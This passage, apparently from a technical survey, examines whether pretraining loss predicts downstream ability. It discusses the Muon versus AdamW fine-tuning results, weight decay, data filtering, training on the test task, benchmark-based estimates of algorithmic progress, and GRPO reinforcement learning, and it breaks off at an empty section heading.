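These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models' scores follow a single curve when plotted against loss. Du's models were still improving their predictions, and the knowledge and skills they gained would outweigh subtler differences between models. The effect of flatness is clearest when the loss can hardly fall any further, a point that Liu and colleagues note is computationally difficult to reach on real large-scale text.

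Du and colleagues also tested models by prompting them, and the results depend only on the probabilities each model assigns. Two models with the same predictions for a prompt will give the same answers, even if they differ internally. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can reveal internal differences that prompting cannot.

### Training past the usual ratio

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, continues to lower the loss.

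Extending pretraining can also make language models harder to fine-tune, according to a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues that Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. With longer pretraining, the parameters became more sensitive to modification. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters, models whose loss rose more also deteriorated more under fine-tuning.

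This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training makes models flatter. But their models, trained on artificial data, had already reached the lowest possible loss, while a model trained on real text is still fitting more detail into a fixed number of parameters. Their probe also didn't change the model's weights, so it could not detect damage from fine-tuning.

An estimate of effective compute counts every reduction in loss as progress. If part of the reduction from a long run comes with greater fragility to fine-tuning, the estimate will be too high for the fine-tuned model, even if it is right for the base model.

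### Weight decay

At each step, weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly by subtracting γλ times its current value, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Many developers use λ = 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, cited earlier for models with similar losses but different downstream results, also reports a case in which models with a higher loss did better downstream.

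The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens per parameter with three strengths of weight decay, which gave losses of 2.6088 for λ = 0.1, 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, and tested them on new questions. The λ = 0.3 model did best, and both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the λ = 0.1 model, which had the lowest loss.

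The lowest and highest losses differ by 0.098 nats. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, cutting compute by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3 would raise the loss by a similar amount, although the formula was fitted to different data.

The results at 20 tokens per parameter are less dramatic. In all four groups of models, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, λ = 1.0 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning. The same value gave the lowest loss in the 4-billion-parameter group, but in the three smaller groups the loss was lowest at 0.5 or 0.6. Lower loss also tended to go with better results overall, but no group had more than ten models, which is too few to estimate that relationship reliably.

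With stronger decay, linear probes for a text's sentiment and topic were generally more accurate at every layer, which fits Liu and colleagues' results. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which suggests that the models had memorised less of their training text. The researchers caution that for very large models with long training runs, a markedly lower loss may be worth more than easier adaptation.

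### How Muon works

Muon is an optimizer that several developers have adopted in place of AdamW. AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately, according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients. (A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.) Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters W together:

1. It adds the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier ones: M ← μM + G.
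2. It factors the sum as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the update along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It then sets every strength to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
3. It updates the parameters: W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate.

If the strengths in Σ are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the parameters a hundred times as far in the strongest direction as in the weakest, while Muon moves them equally far in all three. Exact factoring at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW is still used for the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), the output layer and other parameters that don't suit this method.

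### How much compute Muon saves

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) cites early reports of a saving of about half the compute. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller saving. It compared eleven optimizers, each tuned separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

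In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Many claims of a twofold gain over AdamW therefore reflected a badly tuned baseline.

Wen and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain over AdamW at each model size, counted in training tokens. Muon's gain was as high as 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. With a good implementation, optimizers like Muon need up to 10% more computation per step, so the real saving at the larger size may be close to zero. An equation fitted to 16 runs predicts that at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

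Muon did not improve benchmark scores over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. After 193 billion tokens, the average over ten tests of language understanding and common sense was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. This is weak evidence about whether a gain in loss carries over to benchmark scores, because the gain was so small. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, 10% more text would lower the loss of such a model by only about 0.005 nats, far too little to detect in these scores.

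### When AdamW overtakes Muon

Li and colleagues asked whether Muon's advantage lasts after fine-tuning. They trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text, in nearly 600 pretraining runs. They then fine-tuned them in 29,000 runs on four datasets: GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Alpaca (instructions) and MusicPile (music).

The researchers measured two losses after each fine-tuning run. The loss on held-out text from the new dataset shows how much the model learned, and the loss on held-out web text shows how much it kept. A high learning rate usually improves the first and worsens the second. They therefore tried many learning rates and drew, for each base model, the frontier of the best combinations of the two losses. They considered one optimizer better if its frontier was lower on average.

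Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every size and budget. For models with 60 million parameters, the difference was 0.03 to 0.20 nats between 20 and 160 tokens per parameter. After fine-tuning, Muon did better only when the pretraining run had been short. The table gives the smallest ratio of tokens to parameters at which AdamW did better after fine-tuning.

| Model size | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
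|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The crossover fell steeply with model size, from 320 to 10 tokens per parameter on StackMathQA. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models reach it with progressively less data, but this is true only of data per parameter. Multiplying each StackMathQA ratio by the model size gives about 9.6, 4.8, 4, 6 and 6 billion tokens, so the total hardly changed from 60 million parameters upwards. Because budgets roughly doubled from one test to the next, each figure is uncertain by about a factor of two.

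Either way, modern commercial models are trained on far more text than this. If the pattern held at their scale, all of those trained with Muon would be past the crossover. However, the largest models in the study had 600 million parameters and were trained on at most 24 billion tokens.

The reversal remained when the researchers also chose the pretraining learning rate for its results after fine-tuning. They then tried two standard ways to limit forgetting in the 60-million-parameter models, mixing 10 to 30% web text into the fine-tuning data and penalising changes to parameters that matter for pretraining. Both helped, and on Alpaca and StackMathQA they could delay the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW was still ahead at large budgets, except on StackMathQA at the largest budget with the penalty.

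### Why a lower loss can be less robust

The loss on web text after fine-tuning is the pretraining loss plus the increase from forgetting. In an invented example, a model pretrained with Muon has a loss of 3.00 nats and forgetting adds 0.10, while one pretrained with AdamW has a loss of 3.08 and forgetting adds 0.05. The Muon model is still better after fine-tuning, at 3.10 against 3.13. With much more pretraining, the losses before fine-tuning are 2.80 for Muon and 2.83 for AdamW, and forgetting adds 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. The Muon model is then better before fine-tuning but worse afterward, at 3.00 against 2.93.

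Li and colleagues tested this fragility directly by adding random noise to the parameters of the base models. In all 36 combinations of model size and budget, the models trained with AdamW tolerated more noise, typically 1.4 times as much, before the loss rose by a given amount. The models trained with Muon were therefore more fragile even after short runs, although their lower starting loss made up for it in those cases. Li and colleagues also cite Watts and co-workers, who reduced forgetting with a pretraining method that favours flat solutions, which suggests that flatness helps cause better retention.

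To explain why the balance shifts with more data, they looked at the models' raw scores, or logits. They define the margin-to-spread ratio as

ρ = (correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

If the correct token has a logit of 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, then ρ is 4. The paper proves that a higher ρ guarantees more protection against noise. When the noise on each logit has the same standard deviation as the wrong logits, at least 84% of the wrong tokens are expected to stay below the correct one if ρ is 4, and at least 92% if ρ is 6. Models trained with Muon had a higher ρ than those trained with AdamW after short runs, but a lower one after long runs.

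The theory behind this trend is less complete than the measurements. It compares one step of Muon with one step of ordinary gradient descent on a single matrix that stores pairs of random vectors. As the number of stored pairs per dimension grows, the ratio for gradient descent approaches 3π/8, or about 1.18, times Muon's. But when Li and colleagues replaced the gradient descent step with AdamW's first step, the ratio stayed below Muon's at every budget they tried. The proof therefore explains the shift for gradient descent, but not for the optimizer used in the language models.

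The main experiment also measured only losses and did not test whether any model could solve a problem or write a program. Forgetting web text matters less to a developer who wants a specialised model than to one who wants a general assistant.

Another limit is that Li and colleagues compared the optimizers after the same number of tokens, when Muon had the lower loss. A developer using Muon to save compute would stop earlier, when it reached AdamW's loss. The shorter run might leave a less fragile model, so we can't tell from the reversal which optimizer would be better at equal loss.

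### Benchmark results at 1.2 billion parameters

In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) measured benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning and found the opposite. They trained Llama-style models with 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion and 193 billion tokens, or about 20 and 160 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned each model on Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions and answers, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks: MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP.

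| Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuning optimizer | Average, 24 billion tokens | Average, 193 billion tokens | GSM8K, 193 billion | HumanEval, 193 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 18.3 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 17.5 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 | 24.7 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 | 33.8 | 23.4 |

If Li and colleagues' trend held, a model of this size should be well past the crossover at 160 tokens per parameter. Instead, Muon's lead grew with more pretraining. The best result for a Muon base model was 5.6 points above the best for an AdamW one, and Muon led on tasks including arithmetic and programming. Models pretrained with Muon also kept their lead on mathematics after reinforcement learning.

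The two studies' results on forgetting also differ. In the models trained on 24 billion tokens, pretraining with Muon tended to reduce how much fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss.

The type of fine-tuning may explain some of this. Li and colleagues used 20 million tokens from one narrow dataset at a time, whereas Tulu 3 covers many tasks at once. Zhao and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on held-out fine-tuning data, without considering forgetting.

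A more serious concern is that something may have held back their AdamW run, which would also make Muon's lead on the benchmarks too large. After 193 billion tokens, the pretraining loss was 2.801 for AdamW and 2.738 for Muon. That gap of 0.064 nats is more than ten times what a 1.1-fold saving would produce, and nearly half of what AdamW gained from eight times as much text. Yet Wen and colleagues measured a 1.1-fold saving on almost the same design and data, and Zhao and colleagues took their AdamW settings from that work. Each base model also came from a single pretraining run, and the three random seeds covered only the fine-tuning.

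Even taken at face value, the table shows only that a large reduction in loss from Muon came with better results after fine-tuning. It doesn't compare models at equal loss, so it doesn't show whether the results improved as much as one would expect from the lower loss.

### Changing optimizers between stages

A fair test of two base models also depends on how researchers fine-tune them. Qu and colleagues pretrained one 561-million-parameter model with Muon and another with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. They made sure the two had similar benchmark scores, then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Fine-tuning the Muon model cut its perplexity to 71.6% of the starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. For the Adam model, the figures were 71.9% with Muon and 71.0% with Adam. Fine-tuning both models with Adam would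 have made Muon's pretraining look worse than it was. Li and colleagues avoided this bias by fine-tuning every Muon model with both optimizers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the cost of switching by mixing the two optimizers. At each step, their training program picked Muon with a set probability and AdamW otherwise. Seven probabilities for pretraining and seven for fine-tuning gave 49 combinations, whose scores they split into four parts:

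score = overall average + effect of pretraining optimizer + effect of fine-tuning optimizer + interaction

If matching the optimizers helped, the interaction would be positive for matched pairs. Instead, it ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points with no consistent pattern, including −0.2 for AdamW and +0.2 for Muon. Matching reduced forgetting, but this did not improve the benchmark average.

Results on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta pretrained with AdamW, suggest that the fine-tuning data also affect which optimizer scores higher. After full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, Qu and colleagues measured 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. After fine-tuning on the broader Tulu 3 collection, Zhao and colleagues measured 50.4% with AdamW and 52.3% with Muon.

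The gap in mathematics almost disappeared when Qu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Models fine-tuned with either optimizer then scored about 59.6%. This fits the idea that a mismatched optimizer does harm by disrupting what the model learned in pretraining, since LoRA limits that disruption.

### Large models trained with Muon

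Developers have used Muon or a variant of it to pretrain several large models, including GLM-4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Qu and colleagues count both among the state-of-the-art models of their time. Both went through extensive further training, so any fragility Muon may cause did not prevent the finished models from being strong.

Their success, like that of the commercial mixture-of-experts models, is weaker evidence about efficiency. Isolating Muon's contribution would require an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW to the same loss and fine-tuned with equal care. The largest models that Wen and Zhao's teams trained in pairs had 1.2 billion parameters, and neither team matched the two models in a pair on loss.

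## Better training data, and efficiency measured on benchmarks

Researchers can compare architectures and optimizers by pretraining loss because they can train each one on the same text. This doesn't work for comparing corpora, since changing the text also changes what the loss measures. Researchers who study data therefore usually measure efficiency by benchmark scores. These scores are closer to what users care about, but a corpus can also raise them just by resembling the test.

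### Why loss cannot rank corpora

For a model with predictions Q, the loss on text from a source P has two parts:

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, which is the irreducible loss. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors. Training reduces only the divergence. Because entropy differs between corpora, a model trained and tested on near-identical product listings would reach a very low loss while learning little, and one trained and tested on mathematics papers could have a higher loss but far more ability. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity "a dataset-relative benchmark" and left data out of their experiments.

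Testing every model on one shared text removes the differences in entropy, but it favours whichever corpus most resembles that text. Filtering is another problem because it changes which parts of the web a model predicts well. Suppose a fifth of ordinary web text explains something, and the rest is advertising, small talk and page menus. A filter that keeps only explanations might lower a model's loss on explanations by 0.20 nats and raise it on everything else by 0.05. The average loss on web text would stay the same (0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0), although the model might do much better on exam questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' two Mamba models showed this pattern, with nearly equal losses on neutral web text and very different losses on MMLU answers.

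### Filtering the web with a fixed recipe

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared corpora while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained the same transformer design on different selections of those tokens. The runs ranged from 412 million parameters and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1×10²² FLOP. The full test suite had 53 tasks, and the researchers did not fine-tune the models before testing them.

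Their best corpus came from four steps:

1. Extract the main text from the raw pages. Better extraction software raised the average on 22 core tasks by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's own text files.
2. Apply hand-written rules that remove spam and other unwanted pages.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Score each remaining document with a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text, and keep the best.

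The fourth step mattered most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, depending on the details of the filter. A simple classifier using pairs of adjacent words beat more elaborate methods, and human judgements of quality helped little in choosing documents. The finished corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of these tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, which was trained with seven times the compute. When trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 1.1×10²³ FLOP, it reached 64%. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute, and the two models had similar averages across all 53 tasks.

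Meta did not publish its corpora, and its recipes may differ in other ways, so these savings can only roughly be attributed to data. For the controlled runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web corpora are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. They estimate that the gain Li and colleagues claim for the new corpus is about tenfold.

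The ranking of corpora hardly depended on scale. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 412 million and at 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. Small runs can therefore identify the better corpus, although the size of its advantage may change with scale.

### Seven years of recipes and corpora

An experiment from September 2026 directly compared progress in data with progress in models. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer corpora may matter more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The experimenters trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, using five compute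 budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length. For each combination and budget, the experimenters tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its training corpus. They scored the selected models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and used the scores to calculate compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 versions.

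At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. In units of compute, however, the gains seem to overlap considerably, so multiplying them would exaggerate progress.

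GPT-NeoX, a later open recipe than GPT-2, reached a lower loss than GPT-2's recipe on held-out educational web text but scored worse on the benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, it had scored better than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at smaller budgets, and the experimenters suspect noise in the benchmarks. The reversal at one budget is therefore weak evidence that loss and task performance rank the two recipes differently.

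The choice of benchmarks mattered more clearly for the Pile, which did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, while the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or specialist knowledge might have reversed the ranking. The experimenters expect very different gains on coding or problem-solving benchmarks.

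They also list several reasons why the results may not apply to large models:

- Small models have little capacity, so the quality of what they read matters more. A large model may be able to absorb mediocre text without losing much.
- Heavy filtering leaves less text, and a long training run then has to repeat it.
- Much research on models makes large runs stable or affordable, which brings no gain in a small run that would have worked anyway.
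- The main setting that they tuned was the learning rate, and better tuning could change the gains from model recipes by more than their error bars suggest.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also attributes more of the gain to data than to algorithms, although with much weaker evidence. Its example is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on the 22 core tasks from *DataComp-LM*. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. The essay suggests that 8-fold of this might come from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 6-fold from cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold from software tuned to that hardware. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and the essay's author says he has no experience of training language models.

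### Corpora that teach the test

A filter that favours educational pages gives a model more text that looks like an exam. If the developers also choose the filter by its effect on MMLU scores, the resulting corpus may train the model to answer questions in MMLU's format. The model would then improve much more on MMLU than on other tasks.

Some developers tailor pretraining data to benchmarks directly, by adding practice questions and answers or rewriting documents as questions. Others do so indirectly, by comparing benchmark scores when they choose their data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, in which the actual test questions leak into the training data. The researchers do not consider it cheating, but they argue that it makes comparisons between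 models misleading.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted the following equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and fitted the equation again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, or 30 million tokens, for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 worked problems, or 200 million tokens, for arithmetic.

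The table gives the size of the difference between newer and older models, in percentage points.

| Test | As pretrained | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, answering with a letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, answering with a letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, comparing the full answers | 0.8 | – |
| ARC Challenge, comparing the full answers | 0.1 | – |
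| HellaSwag, comparing the full answers | 1.2 | – |

Newer models had large leads at equal compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but these shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant, once every model had been trained on similar questions. In the usual versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers, and newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions so that the model had to choose a letter, newer models led by more than 11 points. Leaked test questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should do well in both formats. The newer models seem mainly to have learned to answer multiple-choice questions, a skill that Waleffe and colleagues' pure Mamba models had lacked.

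The researchers also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the practice material. The copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further on this material, the lead disappeared. Fine-tuning on it also lowered the pretraining compute at which MMLU scores began to rise, from about 10²² to 6×10²⁰ FLOP.

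After fine-tuning, the newer models still improved the frontier of best scores at each level of compute, but by five to six times less than before. The researchers' equation may also miss a gain, because it counts only total compute and ignores how developers divided it between model size and training text. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute, even though Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, far past the ratio of text to model size that gives the lowest loss for that compute. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, this should have raised its loss by about 0.06 nats, as much as cutting compute roughly sixfold. Better data or methods probably made up the difference. The formula is uncertain here, because it comes from a different corpus and much smaller models.

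The correction is fairer for MMLU than for GSM8K. Choosing a letter is a skill of little value, and a developer can teach it with 30 million tokens at the end of training. But worked arithmetic problems teach methods of calculation. If one base model had learned these methods in pretraining and another had not, 600,000 practice problems could teach them to the second model and hide a true difference between the corpora. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for five harder benchmarks and for 36 models that their developers had already fine-tuned for instructions or chat.

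Both data studies described above are open to this objection. Li and colleagues chose their filters by task scores, and UltraFineWeb used a classifier trained to predict which documents would improve a model's performance. Both the sevenfold saving over Llama 2 and the 12-fold gain from newer corpora were measured without first giving the models the same practice. The saving over Llama 2 is more doubtful because it was measured on MMLU, where the correction removed nearly the whole lead of newer models. A fairer test would fine-tune every model on the same task data before scoring it.

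### Yearly rates on loss and on tasks

The choice of metric also affects estimates of how fast AI software is improving. The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from a perplexity-based study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. If better data improves task performance more than it improves loss, an estimate based on benchmarks should be higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made such an estimate at Epoch AI, with co-authors from Google DeepMind. Single benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models, so they first combined 38 of them into one scale. With 1,324 scores from 179 models, they fitted a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark:

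score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

As in the hinted forecasts, σ is an S-shaped curve, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, they estimated k within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

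e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. With the same yearly rise in b, a k of 0.20, the value from Llama 2, would give a factor of 4.4, and a k of 0.12, the value from Llama 3.1, would give 12. Each value is based on only four models, and the researchers cannot explain why the one from Llama 3.1 is so low. Their full range for the factor is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

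In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, a May 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt also concluded that progress on tasks had been faster than progress on loss. He put algorithmic progress on useful tasks such as software engineering at about 4.5-fold a year over the previous two years. He guessed that progress on loss alone had slowed to somewhat below threefold a year, partly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and to data that improves tasks more than loss. He describes this as a best guess from eyeballing recent gains, and he expects the answer to depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

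| Estimate | Measured on | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small models | About 2.1 | – |
| Recipes and corpora, 2019 to 2025 | Ten easy benchmarks, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
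| Redwood Research | Judgement of useful tasks | About 4.5 | – |

Measuring on benchmarks instead of loss can't be the only cause of the difference between threefold and sixfold, because the lowest figure in the table also comes from benchmarks. So the difference isn't simply the extra progress that loss fails to capture.

The two measures also differ in how they treat training after pretraining. Perplexity describes base models, while the combined scale includes fine-tuned products and reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Any gain from that extra training raises b, even if pretraining did not improve. The 2019-to-2025 experiment left out everything after pretraining.

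The estimates also select models differently. A study that follows the best models at each date records the choices of the most successful developers. Following the highest b selects models that did unusually well for their compute, some perhaps by luck or by training on the test task. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because those models' own training compute understates the total compute used to produce them. That avoids one source of exaggeration, but they did not give every model the same training on the test task before evaluating it.

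The periods and scales also differ. Task performance has plausibly improved faster than loss, because developers have put so much effort into improvements that target tasks. But the measured rates are too uncertain to establish this, since a range of 1 to 50 includes 3.

### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

The yearly figures assume that a method's compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that, at training compute C, the reducible loss is a/C^p under an old method and b/C^q under a new one. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(q/p − 1). With invented exponents of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so a method tested at 10¹⁷ FLOP would have a gain 32 times as large at 10²³ FLOP.

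Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most historical progress on loss came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3×10²² FLOP, they estimate that the innovations they counted give a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over a 2012-style LSTM. The switch to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the better balance of model size and training text behind Chinchilla contributes another factor of 3.7. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations give a gain of only about 20-fold.

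The scale-dependent share is more reliable than the total, which depends on small differences between fitted exponents. The paper's conference abstract, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a total of 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold, with a share close to 90%. The total also leaves out gains from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues consider threefold an upper limit for those gains, and including it would lower the scale-dependent share to about 78%.

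*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how this can distort a yearly rate. In its hypothetical example, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs, and the transformer's advantage grows tenfold as the runs grow. A study that compared every model with the old LSTMs would record tenfold algorithmic progress, even though nobody improved an algorithm in those years. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case for sparse models. Mixture-of-experts transformers appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year as compute grows when they are compared with LSTMs, but show no gain when compared with dense transformers, which the researchers treat as half as efficient at every scale.

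That constant is probably too low for large runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the AI research group Forethought, cites Tian and colleagues, who found a sevenfold gain at about 10²² FLOP and that the gain grows with compute. If the constant is too low, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the progress on loss.

Small experiments can miss the most valuable methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting attention heads share keys and values, gave no gain in training at that size. Several large models use it because memory is a serious constraint for them. Three other methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain, measured on loss with the data held fixed. One of them, FlashAttention, performs the same calculation faster,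 so part of that gain probably reflects speed rather than a lower loss for the same number of operations.

Data filtering may depend on scale in the opposite direction. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The limited supply of text is one likely reason. The 3.8-trillion-token corpus from *DataComp-LM* is large enough for the runs in that study, but a developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about four times.

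This affects the comparison between data and model recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the gain from data was more than three times as large. Every recipe in that experiment was a transformer and used its best balance of model size and training text, so the comparison left out both of the large scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. It also left out mixture-of-experts models. With a million times as much compute, the gain from model recipes should be larger and the gain from filtering may be smaller, so data's advantage could be much smaller or even reversed.

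## Reinforcement learning and long agentic tasks

After pretraining, developers usually train leading models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many then work as agents, which run programs, search files or browse the web, and choose each action after seeing the result of the last.

Pretraining loss could be a poor guide to how well a model performs after reinforcement learning or on long agentic tasks. Reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers the base model already sometimes produces, and two base models with the same average loss can differ in how many problems they have a real chance of solving. On long tasks, a difference in reliability too small to notice on a single step can determine whether the model finishes.

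### What reinforcement learning needs from the base model

In mathematics and programming, a program can check an answer automatically, by comparing it with the known result or running the code on tests. GRPO, the method that Nakamura and colleagues applied to their sparse models, uses these checks as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
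3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer when the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and 92% contain none when the chance is 1%.

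A base model therefore needs good coverage, which means giving good answers enough probability to turn up in a limited number of samples. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p is the chance that a single answer to a problem is right,

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten answers are correct, the estimate of pass@3 is 53%.

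### Ten problems and two models with equal loss

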